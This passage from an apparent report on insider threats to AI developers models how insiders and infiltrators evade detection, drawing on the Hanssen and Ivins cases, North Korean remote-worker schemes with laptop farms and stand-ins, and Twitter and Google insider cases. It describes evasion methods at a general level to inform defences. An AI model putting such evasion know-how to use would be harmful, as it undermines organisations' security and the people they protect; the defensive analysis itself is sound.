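| Length of service | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 |
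| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |

The typical loss is four times as large among the longest-serving offenders as among those in their first year. Seniority probably explains much of this, because people tend to be promoted as they serve longer, and owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $125,000 for managers and $50,000 for other employees. Whether the larger losses come from tenure or seniority may not matter much to someone designing access rules, since organisations give long-serving staff more authority and those who turn dishonest use it.

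If every organisation in the survey had made new staff wait a year before they could handle money or approve payments, the wait would have affected at most 10% of the frauds. A two-year wait would have affected about a fifth, if the cases in the 1–5 year group were spread evenly. These frauds also caused smaller losses, and the wait would have delayed some of them without preventing them.

In the table, 55% of the offenders had served five years or less, but the survey doesn't show what share of all employees these newer staff made up, so it can't establish whether they were more likely to commit fraud. They were about three times as likely as longer-serving staff to do so if they made up 30% of the workforce, but only about a third as likely if they made up 80%. AI developers have grown quickly and many of their employees are recent hires, so most of their dishonest insiders will probably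 be recent hires too, even if length of service has no effect on honesty.

The same problem affects the records of spies. To tell whether risk rises or falls with tenure, a researcher would need to know how long everyone who held a clearance and stayed loyal had served.

### What caught offenders suggest about the detection rate

All these records leave out people who were never caught, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. They are therefore useful for setting a rough upper limit on the detection rate for an infiltrator who is waiting.

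The median fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months. If the chance of discovery were constant, it would be about 5.6% a month. On the same assumption, it would be about 3% a month for owners and executives, whose frauds lasted a median of 23 months. Jaros and colleagues could date 79 of their cases, and 47 of those people had been taking material for more than two years before their arrest, which works out at about 2% a month.

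While stealing, these people moved money, carried papers out in gym bags or met foreign agents, any of which could have left evidence. An infiltrator who is only waiting does none of this, and so should be caught at an even lower rate. Of the two illustrative rates used earlier, 1% a month therefore seems more realistic than 5%. At 1%, nearly four in five infiltrators would get through a two-year wait.

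### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

Governments have long tried to catch insiders who have turned by repeating the background check every few years. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) gives two examples of how this can fail. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen began spying three years after his background investigation, and the Navy analyst Jonathan Pollard began five years after a reinvestigation.

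Both may have been loyal when investigators last vetted them, but repeated checks have also missed people who were already spying. Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six Americans who passed a security screening and kept their clearances while committing espionage. They point out that the screening process was never designed to detect spying in progress.

Wood and Wiskoff complained in 1992 that the government spent most of its effort on screening applicants and too little on people who already had access, and Herbig and Wiskoff repeated the point ten years later. The United States has since been replacing periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting, which draws on criminal, financial and other records. The main benefit is that problems can be found sooner. With a check every five years, an arrest or a bankruptcy is on average two and a half years old when someone reviews it, whereas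 an automated check can find it soon after it enters the records.

But checking records helps only if they contain warning signs. Of the 83 people whom Jaros and colleagues studied, 21 had shown financial behaviour that could count against a clearance and 25 had shown criminal conduct, so at least 37 (45%) had shown neither. Many of the 83 wanted money, but more from greed than from debt, and greed doesn't appear in a credit report. A search for unexplained income would also have missed most recent spies, since 68% of those who began after 1990 received no payment. Fraudsters are a little easier to spot, since ACFE found that 39% lived beyond their means, but only 4% had a previous fraud conviction.

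False alarms are a further problem. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one of the problems that the clearance rules warn about, such as heavy drinking or financial irresponsibility. Suppose there are ten spies among a million cleared staff, and that 10% of the honest staff have similar problems. Screening for these problems would flag eight spies and about 100,000 innocent people. Such a problem can be a reason to talk to someone, and perhaps to help them, but it is very weak evidence that they are a spy.

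Continuous vetting would be harder for AI developers than for the government. A private company usually has less access to official records, and privacy and employment law may limit how often it can check them. The vetting might be more useful if the company limited it to the few people who can access model weights or approve changes to a training pipeline, and told them about it when they took the job.

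### Who reports a suspicious approach

Colleagues notice things that databases don't record. Jaros et al. found that in 32 of the 83 cases, someone had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. A quarter of the 83 had told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

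Reporting can also stop a recruitment before it produces an insider. *Economic Espionage*, by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment that MITRE psychologists ran in 2020. They sent three LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. The messages were based on real ones and appeared to come from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. Each was more openly suspicious than the last. No more than 39% of the employees reported them.

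A 39% reporting rate is low for messages designed to look suspicious, but it could still make careless recruiting risky. If employees decide independently whether to report an approach, a recruiter who contacts three of them has a 77% chance of being reported at least once, and one who contacts five has a 92% chance. A single report can lead security staff to everyone else the recruiter has contacted, including anyone who replied.

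A patient recruiter would approach one carefully chosen person, who would probably not report the approach even if they refused. The recruiter may also be someone they know. Friends and relatives recruited 11 of the 27 Americans who were drawn into spying after 1990, as Velazquez had recruited Montes in the 1980s. Most people would find it much harder to report a friend than an unknown account on LinkedIn.

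MITRE says other organisations can reuse its method. An AI developer could use it to compare the reporting rates of new and long-serving staff, which would show whether people become more alert to such approaches with experience or just more used to ignoring them.

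## Robert Hanssen and Bruce Ivins: long-serving insiders in oversight roles

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001 and for part of that time supervised a study of possible Soviet spies inside the FBI. Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist, supplied samples and information to the investigation of the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and the government later concluded that he had mailed the letters. Both men had served longer than any waiting period an employer is likely to set, and their positions gave them some control over evidence that might have exposed them.

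### Hanssen's path to the mole hunt

Hanssen joined the FBI on 12 January 1976 and received a Top Secret clearance the same day. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) dates his first approach to Soviet military intelligence to November 1979, three years and ten months after he joined. He had moved to counterintelligence work eight months earlier, after just over three years' service, so a rule requiring two or even three years' service for such work would not have delayed him. The rule would also not have kept sensitive information from him, because while he was still working on ordinary crime in New York, he spent hours in an unmonitored file room and worked out who some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources were.

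Hanssen is hard to classify as either an infiltrator or an insider who turned. The inspector general's team thought the personality he already had when he joined the FBI, including a lifelong fascination with spying, probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there. But they did not conclude that he had joined in order to spy.

Hanssen's first period of spying ended in 1981, when his wife caught him reading a message from his handlers. The second, from 1985 to 1991, did far more damage. By then he had worked in a budget office that saw sensitive material from the whole intelligence division, and in the unit that analysed Soviet espionage. He returned to that unit as a supervisor in 1987, and later told investigators that its broad access had made the job "overwhelmingly attractive".

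The FBI was trying to explain the loss of two KGB officers, Valery Martynov and Sergei Motorin, who had secretly worked for it. Hanssen had betrayed both in October 1985, a few months after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames did the same. Wise recounts in *Spy* that in 1988 two FBI analysts began reading decades of reports from defectors and informers for hints of a traitor in the bureau. Hanssen supervised them and was responsible for the study.

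Hanssen may not have needed to sabotage the review of old allegations of Soviet penetration that he ran. It appears to be the project that, according to the Office of the Inspector General, worked through the allegations in date order, had reached only the 1960s by late 1988, and ended unfinished the next summer. But running it showed him what the FBI knew. The FBI agent Pluta records in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* that on 18 July 1988 Hanssen left the KGB more than 530 pages, including a Top Secret review of alleged Soviet penetrations. The KGB's package for him contained $25,000.

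His work also helped him judge when to stop. In Axelrod and Iliev's model of surprise, the owner of a hidden resource has to estimate its chance of surviving, and Hanssen's job gave him some of the information he needed to do this. He broke off contact in December 1991, when he knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new joint search for spies. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the inspector general's team doubted this. In later years he searched the FBI's case files for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages. According to Pluta, he had also betrayed Martynov, Motorin and a third Soviet source expressly to protect himself, since any of them might have learned about him and told the Americans.

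### The checks he never faced

In 25 years at the FBI, Hanssen never took a polygraph test or filled in a financial disclosure form. The FBI repeated his background check once, in 1996, almost 17 years after he first spied. The investigators did not interview him, could not see his personnel file or credit reports, and spoke mainly to referees he had chosen. They still found several warning signs, which the FBI left unresolved.

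It is hard to know how much the missing checks would have helped. Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying. Hanssen told investigators that a proper financial disclosure rule would have deterred him most. He may not be a reliable witness to his own motives, but his claim is plausible because he had been depositing KGB cash in a savings account under his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

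People noticed warning signs. In 1987 Hanssen revealed secrets to a Soviet defector he was interviewing, and colleagues quietly tried to limit what he could see. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the matter, and no procedure required him to pass it on. Hanssen later broke into colleagues' computers, grew nervous, and reported it himself, claiming he had done it to demonstrate poor security. His managers accepted this explanation. In 1993 he approached a Russian officer in a garage and said he was from the FBI. Russia protested, the FBI opened an investigation, and Hanssen followed its progress on the bureau's computer system.

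Some of these incidents had a plausible innocent explanation, and the FBI had no central place where anyone could look at them together. In 1997 Earl Pitts, another FBI agent caught spying, told the bureau he had heard about Hanssen's hacking. According to *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, 2002), the FBI did not follow this up because it already knew about the incident. The FBI had become so used to Hanssen's odd behaviour that further reports of it seemed less important.

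By 1995 Hanssen had failed as a manager, and the FBI made him a liaison officer at the State Department, partly to get him out of the way. For six years there, nobody supervised him or reviewed his performance. He kept his access to the FBI's case system and ran thousands of searches unrelated to his job. The system could log such searches, but the FBI examined the logs only after somebody had made an allegation. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs thought routine auditing would surely have flagged him.

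### How the FBI identified him

The FBI spent years in the 1990s investigating a CIA officer for what turned out to be Hanssen's crimes. It never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting the spy might be one of them.

The evidence against Hanssen came from Russians. Time's *The FBI Spy* reports that in 2000 an informer provided a piece of a black rubbish bag, on which the FBI's laboratory found two of Hanssen's fingerprints. The same effort produced a recording of a telephone call he made in 1986. The publisher of Wise's book says the KGB's file on him cost $7 million. The FBI brought Hanssen back to headquarters, where it could watch him, and arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

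Hanssen went uncaught for 255 months after his first contact with Soviet intelligence. At a detection rate of 1% a month, he would have had about an 8% chance of lasting that long. His case is famous because he lasted so long, so it can't establish the usual detection rate, but the FBI's internal checks seem to have added very little to the chance of catching him.

In 2003 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI create a permanent unit to look for spies in its own ranks. In 2007 the office reported that, after a follow-up review and another case of spying, the FBI had agreed to do so.

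### The scientist who kept the flask

Bruce Ivins began working on anthrax in 1980 at the Army's institute for infectious diseases in Maryland. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), which sets out the case against him, traces the spores in the letters to a flask labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had prepared in 1997 and kept in his laboratory's cold room. He was alone in that laboratory for long hours on the nights before each mailing, which was unusual for him and which he could not explain. The department suggests he acted because the anthrax vaccine programme he had spent his career on was failing, and says the attacks revived it.

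Investigators relied on Ivins as an expert and as the keeper of the flask, although his job, unlike Hanssen's, did not involve checking other people's conduct. In 2002 they collected samples from every laboratory known to hold the Ames strain of anthrax, and Ivins supplied the ones from RMR-1029. The department calls his samples "questionable". For years, when asked, he said that an Army site in Utah had made the spores in the flask. He did not acknowledge adding some of his own until September 2004, after the FBI had started reading his notebooks. He also suggested other suspects, including his two best friends.

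Investigators also needed to know who had taken spores from the flask, and Ivins kept the log. They found that it contained a 100-millilitre arithmetic error and omitted 14 withdrawals. In all, about 220 millilitres of an original stock of about a litre was unaccounted for before the attacks.

An honest scientist could also have kept a bad log, and would have had to hand over samples as Ivins did. But the FBI had to depend on a possible suspect for the history of its main piece of evidence. If somebody else had kept the log or drawn the samples, the FBI would have had less reason to doubt them.

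### A case no court tested

Ivins died on 29 July 2008 after an overdose, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the evidence against him was never tested at trial.

In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the FBI's methods and found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask RMR-1029, which the Justice Department had called the conclusive source, but the link was weaker than the department had claimed. The evidence that one of Ivins's disputed samples had come from a different source was also weaker than claimed. The council did not assess the rest of the case, such as his night work, and took no position on his guilt.

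With a court's permission, a panel of behavioural experts examined Ivins's psychiatric records and published its findings the same year. The panel supported the department's conclusion. It also found that he had a serious psychiatric history before the Army employed him, which the Army could have learned of and which would have disqualified him from a security clearance. This is useful evidence of a failure in screening, but the panel already knew what the government had accused him of, which makes warning signs much easier to recognise. Its chairman had also long been a consultant to the FBI.

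If Ivins was guilty, the pressures that the department describes reached a crisis point about two decades after he started at the institute, so no waiting period would have mattered. Even if someone else sent the letters, the controls had much the same weakness, because the institute could not reliably determine who had taken what from the flask.

### How reliability programmes work

The US military and the Department of Energy have long run reliability programmes for people who work with nuclear weapons. The Army introduced one for its biological laboratories after the anthrax letters. A typical programme starts with a background investigation, a medical and psychological assessment, drug testing and an interview. An official responsible for the sensitive work then decides whether to certify the person for a particular post.

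After that, supervisors, medical staff and colleagues watch for changes in the person's health or behaviour, and the programme repeats its formal checks. Participants must report their own problems, such as an arrest or a new prescription, and worrying changes in colleagues. If a concern arises, the official can take the person off sensitive work immediately while others look into it. The removal is meant as a precaution, so someone who has just had surgery or a bereavement can return without it counting against them.

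For the most dangerous tasks, programmes add a two-person rule, and both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Unlike a tenure requirement, these duties last as long as the person holds the post, so an engineer in their twentieth year of nuclear work has the same obligations as one in their first.

Under a strict two-person rule, Ivins could not have spent those nights alone with the flask, but a companion might not have understood what he was doing. According to the Justice Department, two laboratory technicians spent years growing spores for him. One thought the new spores were replacing an exhausted stock, and the other thought they were being added to it. Nobody had added anything to RMR-1029 since 1997, and investigators never found out what happened to the new spores. A two-person rule offers little protection when the second person is a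 junior colleague who assumes that the senior expert has a good reason for everything.

The two-person rule suits Hanssen's work less well, because putting a second person beside every analyst who reads a file would be impractical. The closest substitute is to have someone else review the search logs. This detects misuse only after it has happened, but Hanssen would have found it very hard to explain his searches for his own name.

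### Cost, false alarms and hidden illness

A second qualified person is expensive, especially in a small laboratory where few people know the work. In 2009 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered whether all American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens should have to run a reliability programme. It advised against this because the evidence that the extra measures would stop insiders was too limited to justify the burden on research.

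That objection is fair if the rule covers thousands of scientists, but weaker if it covers only a few tasks, such as removing material from a master stock or working beside it at night. Ivins rarely worked at night, so requiring a companion during those hours would have placed little burden on the institute in a normal month.

False alarms can do serious harm. Many people told the FBI that they suspected Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at Ivins's institute, and by August 2002 the public knew that he was under investigation. The Justice Department later excluded him as a suspect because he had never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept the flask. The FBI also suspected a CIA officer of Hanssen's spying, and the CIA suspended the officer for nearly two years. The FBI's leaders were concerned about false alarms when they rejected random polygraph tests after Ames's arrest in 1994.

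Temporary removal is meant to reduce this harm. Moving someone to other work for two weeks while a colleague checks a log is much less damaging than naming them as a suspect. But it stays harmless only if it happens often enough, and to enough respected people, that nobody infers much from it.

The hardest objection is that if people can lose their access for seeing a psychiatrist, some will avoid treatment or conceal it, and the programme will know less about them than before. Most people with a mental illness are no danger to anyone, so a rule that excludes them all would also turn away many capable people. Programmes can instead assess whether a person is currently fit for the work, whatever the diagnosis, and let people return quickly. That should help, but a scientist whose whole career depends on one laboratory still has a reason to conceal an illness.

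Many of these safeguards were also designed to find people who are unwell or under strain, and a patient insider may be neither. Hanssen didn't drink heavily, gamble or take drugs. He went to mass every day and was strongly anti-communist. His debts became severe only in the late 1990s. A reliability programme might well have certified him for most of his career. The safeguards most likely to stop someone like him are therefore those that don't depend on judging character, such as the two-person rule and the audit of searches.

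### More access with less scrutiny

Long service tends to widen a person's access, for the good reason that experienced people can do more. It also tends to reduce scrutiny, because colleagues stop wondering about them and may need their help to understand the records. In the model of the waiting adversary, both the growing prize and the falling detection rate make waiting more worthwhile.

A formal waiting period can make this worse if the employer relaxes its monitoring once the period ends. Suppose an organisation can spread a fixed amount of monitoring over an employee's first ten years. It could concentrate the monitoring in a two-year waiting period, with a detection rate of 4% a month during the period and 0.5% a month afterwards, or keep the rate at 1.2% a month throughout. The monthly rates add up to the same total under both plans.

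| Chance of remaining undetected | Strict for two years, then relaxed | Same rate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltrator, at the end of year two | 38% | 75% |
| Infiltrator, at the end of year ten | 23% | 23% |
| Insider who turns after six years, at the end of year ten | 79% | 56% |

The first plan catches more infiltrators before they gain full access, which is a real advantage if the organisation can achieve a 4% monthly detection rate against people who are behaving well. That is doubtful, because such people give it so little to find. Monitoring should find more once an insider starts copying files or banking unexplained cash, but under the first plan the organisation has mostly stopped looking by then. A patient insider who knew when monitoring would be relaxed would also know when to begin.

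The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that employees with unusually broad access face more frequent background checks and polygraph tests, and fuller financial disclosure, however long they had served. For an AI developer, that would mean watching its security staff and safety evaluators at least as closely as its new engineers.

People in oversight roles also need oversight. The inspector general proposed rotating senior officials from the CIA and other agencies through the FBI's counterespionage section. He also recommended a written rule requiring employees to withdraw from any spying investigation in which they might be suspects. In 1988 such a rule could have removed Hanssen from the mole study, because he had worked in the Soviet Analytical Unit before the losses the FBI was trying to explain. It might have removed many of his colleagues for the same reason,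 and the FBI would then have needed outsiders to do the work.

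## North Korean remote workers: infiltrators who are paid while they wait

Hanssen and Ivins worked under their real names. For about eight years, North Korea has been placing skilled workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names, mainly to earn money for the state. The FBI says there are thousands of these workers. They are infiltrators because they deceived the employer before joining, but most of them want the job itself.

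### How the scheme works

A worker first needs an identity, preferably an American one. North Korean teams steal identities, buy stolen ones, or pay people for the use of theirs. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, a summary of Verizon's 2026 data breach report, puts the number of stolen identities at around 15,000. The teams also rent professional networking accounts with years of real activity, so that applicants can show an established history.

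The interview is usually by video. Fortune (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike thinks some workers very likely use software that changes their face in real time, which would let one person apply for the same job several times. Other teams have a better English speaker take the interview. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, describes getting into a team's online workspaces and following a recruit called Jasmine, who had no technical skills. Her job was to speak English to clients while her colleagues did the technical work, and she had an interview with a chief executive within days of arriving.

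After making an offer, the employer mails a laptop to an American address. A paid helper there keeps it on and online, often alongside other laptops in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker, who may be in China or Russia, controls it through remote desktop software or a small device that relays the keyboard, screen and mouse. To the employer, the connection seems to come from the helper's home.

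The worker then does the job, or pays a freelancer in a country such as Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. The wages go abroad through a shell company or a borrowed bank account. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the North Korean government receives 85–90% of what the workers bring in.

### Companies reached and money earned

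In one of the best-documented cases, a Massachusetts court sentenced two Americans in April 2026 for helping North Koreans get remote jobs. Kejia Wang received nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang received seven years and eight months. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, their group used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies between about 2021 and October 2024, earning more than $5 million for North Korea.

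The scheme has continued. In September 2026 federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) quotes an FBI official saying that each laptop might represent one company that had hired a North Korean. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping a group that allegedly took more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026.

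Estimates of the total vary widely. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million for 2024, while CSO Online's *Behavioral XDR and threat intel nab North Korean fake IT worker* (2026) gives $250–500 million a year.

Some of the employers do sensitive work. In the Wang case, someone overseas took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The intrusion lasted about ten and a half weeks, from around 19 January to 2 April 2024. The Justice Department doesn't give the worker's start date, so we can't tell whether a waiting period would have protected the data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the FBI is investigating a North Korean who apparently worked remotely for a US federal agency. Greig adds that the workers are now looking for identities that would qualify them for jobs requiring a security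 clearance.

### From 25 minutes to more than a year

In 2024, KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to recognise security threats, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, according to *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024). His new laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it. Security software raised an alert at about 9:55 one evening in July. The man blamed a problem with his router, declined a call and stopped answering. The security team cut off the laptop at about 10:20, before he had taken anything.

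Most placements last much longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a security company's review of the break-ins it investigated in 2025, reports that North Korean workers went undiscovered for a median of 122 days. Several stayed for more than a year. Earnings in the court cases suggest a similar length. The Wang group's earnings averaged about $50,000 per company, and those in the later indictment about $43,000. If the typical job paid $10,000 a month, that is four or five months' wages.

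A median of four months implies a detection rate of about 16% a month, if the rate is constant. That is far above the 1% that seemed realistic for an infiltrator who is waiting quietly. These workers also behave well at work, but their false identities and distant locations keep producing evidence. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes a case in which investigators reviewed six months of login records for three suspected workers in healthcare. All three had repeatedly connected through services that hide a user's location, and their activity peaked at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time.

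The 16% is probably too high, though, because Mandiant can only measure the workers somebody found. Many of the companies whose laptops were still running in Texas in September 2026 presumably didn't know they had hired a North Korean worker.

The workers often behave like very good employees. Cyberleaf, another security company, quotes investigators who watched one suspected worker for weeks and called him a "hard worker" who often worked six days a week. It also quotes Mandiant's Carmakal as saying that in most cases his company investigates, the North Korean is only delivering code and collecting pay.

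The FBI, by contrast, says the workers "almost always exfiltrate data". Both statements can be true, because most workers have to record their screens to prove to their supervisors that they are working. Copies of whatever they see therefore leave the company even when nobody intends to steal it. For an AI developer, a recording of someone reading training code could be a serious leak. Fortune (2026) reports that some workers also pass information to North Korea's hackers.

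Extortion tends to come after the job ends. The security company Sophos notes that a worker may copy data within days of starting and use it only after losing the job. Some workers have published stolen code when the former employer refused to pay, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns*. Greig reports that paid helpers have made threats in person at companies that removed the workers' accounts.

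### What a salary does to the cost of waiting

A sponsor who takes most of an infiltrator's salary makes money each month the infiltrator waits, so the monthly cost c in the model of the waiting adversary is negative.

Suppose the job pays $10,000 a month, of which $2,000 goes to American helpers and the worker's upkeep and $8,000 goes to the sponsor. (In the Wang case, the six American helpers received about 14% of the earnings.) Suppose also that the sponsor is fully patient, the detection rate is 5% a month, and the data behind the gate would sell for $100,000. The table compares this sponsor with one who has to *spend* $8,000 a month to keep an infiltrator in place.

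| Length of gate | Value of waiting if each month costs $8,000 | Value of waiting if each month earns $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 12 months | −$20,000 | $128,000 |
| 24 months | −$84,000 | $142,000 |
| 48 months | −$138,000 | $155,000 |

A one-year waiting period is enough to deter the first sponsor but not the second, who collects more pay over a four-year wait than over a one-year wait.

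The last column rises because the job is worth more than the data. At a 5% detection rate, a new worker can expect to bring in $160,000 before being detected. A sponsor in this position would do best to leave the data alone and keep the worker employed, with or without a gate. This fits Carmakal's description of most cases.

For a prize worth more than $160,000, a longer gate reduces the sponsor's expected gain, but never below zero. If the prize were worth $10 million, a two-year gate would reduce the expected gain to about $3 million. That reduction comes entirely from the chance of detection, not from the cost of waiting.

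The example slightly overstates the weakness of waiting periods. The sponsor could have placed the same worker at another company for similar pay, so the salary isn't entirely a reward for waiting at this one. But the sponsor would still break even by waiting, and because workers often hold several jobs at once, they may not have to give up the other job at all.

The threat of punishment adds little deterrence, because the American helpers bear most of the legal risk. The Wangs went to prison, but the eight other defendants indicted in the case in June 2025 were still at large in April 2026. Long sentences may make helpers scarcer and more expensive, raising the currently low cost of each placement.

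The model also helps explain why extortion follows dismissal. While the job continues, an extortion attempt would put future wages at risk. After dismissal, the worker no longer has those wages to lose by using whatever they copied. An employer who suspects someone should therefore cut off access before saying anything. The worker still keeps what they have already taken, so the potential harm depends on how much they could reach before the cutoff.

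### Keeping workers out

Ordinary background checks have a poor record against this scheme. Nisos' *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026) explains that they test whether an identity is real, not whether it belongs to the applicant. KnowBe4's check came back clean because the identity was a real American's. Some forgeries are crude enough for a careful reader to catch. IntelFusions describes two employees of one company whose photos of Chinese identity cards showed the same physical damage because both were of the same card. Comparing the two files could have revealed this, but a recruiter normally sees one at a time.

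Checks that require a live person are better, but helpers have learned to pass them. The FBI says only that live verification, or asking for a US passport, can "raise friction" for these workers. It also says the workers pay Americans to appear on camera, give fingerprints and take urine tests on their behalf.

In-person meetings have the same weakness if they happen only once. In *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), the United States, Japan, South Korea and several other governments recommend in-person interviews but warn that stand-ins now make contact in person too. The alert gives no figures on how many workers such interviews have stopped. A stand-in can collect a laptop or sit through a morning of introductions, but would find it much harder to come to an office every week and discuss technical work that somebody else is doing.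 Requiring regular attendance should therefore exclude nearly all of these workers, although this is inferred from how the scheme works, not measured. It would also exclude honest applicants who live too far away.

### Finding them after they start

The clearest successes have come from monitoring devices and logins. KnowBe4's security software caught its new engineer within minutes. In August 2025 another company hired a suspected North Korean to work on its Salesforce data. According to CSO Online, he first logged in from China for several days, which the monitoring software accepted as normal. He then connected through Texas on an unapproved device, using a location-hiding service that North Korean workers favour. The software flagged the change, and the company removed him ten days after hiring him. It later turned on a setting that restricts logins to approved regions.

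Security companies that sell these tools chose which cases to publish, so the cases don't show how often the tools fail. The FBI says the workers have adapted by spreading their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that one raid does less damage. It also warns that aggressive controls are unusually likely to harm legitimate employees, since many honest people work odd hours or use software that hides their location. A login from an unexpected place is a good reason to ask someone for a video call, but not to dismiss them.

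### What limited early access adds

KnowBe4 keeps new staff in a highly restricted part of its network, without access to the systems that run its products, so even if the malware had gone unnoticed for a week, it would probably have done little damage. The company with the Salesforce data gave its new hire access to something worth stealing almost at once, and avoided harm because it found him quickly.

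At Mandiant's implied detection rate of 16% a month, an employer would find about 65% of these workers before a six-month gate opened and about 98.5% before a two-year gate did. If the true rate is only 1% a month, most would get through either gate. A gate can therefore be quite useful against this group, but only if someone checks the workers' devices, locations and identities while they are being paid to wait.

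Even when waiting periods and graduated access work well, they only limit what a worker can reach. The employer still pays wages to a sanctioned government, and the worker still sees everything a new colleague sees. An effective identity check prevents all of this because the worker is never hired. But it doesn't stop an infiltrator who applies under their own name, as Ana Montes did at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

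## Insider cases at Twitter, Google, xAI and OpenAI

Five people accused of insider offences at Twitter, Google, xAI and OpenAI all applied for their jobs under their own names. Juries have convicted two of them, and the claims against the other three are allegations. One of those three, former OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, is due to stand trial in January 2027 and is presumed innocent. Comparing each person's start date with the date of their first proven or alleged hostile act roughly shows which waiting periods would have ended before that act.

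### Two Twitter employees and a Saudi official

Twitter hired Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running, in August 2013. On 3 November that year it hired Ahmad Abouammo, an American who helped celebrities, journalists and brands in the Middle East use the service. *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), an FBI agent's affidavit, describes how an official who worked for a member of the Saudi royal family got to know both men after they joined.

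Abouammo met the official on 13 June 2014, during a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. They met again in London on 5 December, when the official gave him a watch. Abouammo later tried to sell it for at least $20,000. A week after the London meeting, he looked up the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi government who had more than a million followers. He returned to the critic's account six more times by late February 2015. The official paid him at least $300,000 in all, much of it after he left Twitter in May 2015.

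Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi marketing company, acted as the intermediary and phoned Alzabarah on 16 February 2015. On 14 May, Alzabarah spent less than 12 hours in the Washington area, having told his wife that the royal's office had asked to see him. Within a week of returning, he began looking up users' private details. On 6 June he looked up four accounts within half an hour, and later that day the official saved a note about the same four users in the official's email account. By November, Alzabarah had looked up more than 6,000 accounts, about 5,500 of them on a single day in June.

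About six months passed between the official's first meeting with Abouammo and the first look-up, and about three between Almutairi's call to Alzabarah and the start of the mass look-ups. An infiltrator placed at Twitter would have needed four to eight times as long to get through a two-year gate. The known payments to Abouammo also total less than the $480,000 that a two-year wait cost the sponsor in the earlier hypothetical.

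Neither man needed users' private details for his job. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access to an internal tool for viewing profiles, presumably meaning he had kept a permission from before the company tightened its rules. A tenure requirement does not prevent such privilege creep, because it adds permissions as people serve longer and removes none. After December 2015, Twitter restricted user data to staff whose duties required it, a rule that would have denied both men access however long they had served.

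Good performance didn't distinguish Alzabarah from honest colleagues either. On 5 November 2015, more than five months after the mass look-ups began, he wrote a note celebrating an apparent promotion to the fifth of six engineering grades. In the same note he thanked the official and said he was even prouder of the work he did for him.

Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015. He admitted looking at the accounts but said he was only curious. The company took his laptop and escorted him out at about 4:30 p.m. FBI agents watched him meet an associate that evening, so they already had some interest in him, though Wu doesn't say how he was first detected. At about seven the next morning, he boarded a flight with his wife and daughter, on their way to Saudi Arabia. He resigned by email during the flight. He had still not returned when prosecutors charged him in 2019.

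Abouammo stayed in the United States. When FBI agents visited his home in October 2018, he went to another room and emailed them an invoice for consultancy work, which he appears to have created while they waited. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes. A judge sentenced him that December to 42 months in prison, and he appealed.

### Engineers who used the access they had

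Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains AI models. According to the federal indictment, he uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files covered Google's AI chips and the systems that let thousands of those chips work together. He copied the material into the notes application on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded those, which made it harder to see where they had come from.

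His job entitled him to read this material, and he had held that job for more than two years when he started copying. The first uploads came a few weeks before a Chinese start-up offered him a post as its chief technology officer, though prosecutors may not know of every earlier contact. He later founded his own company in China.

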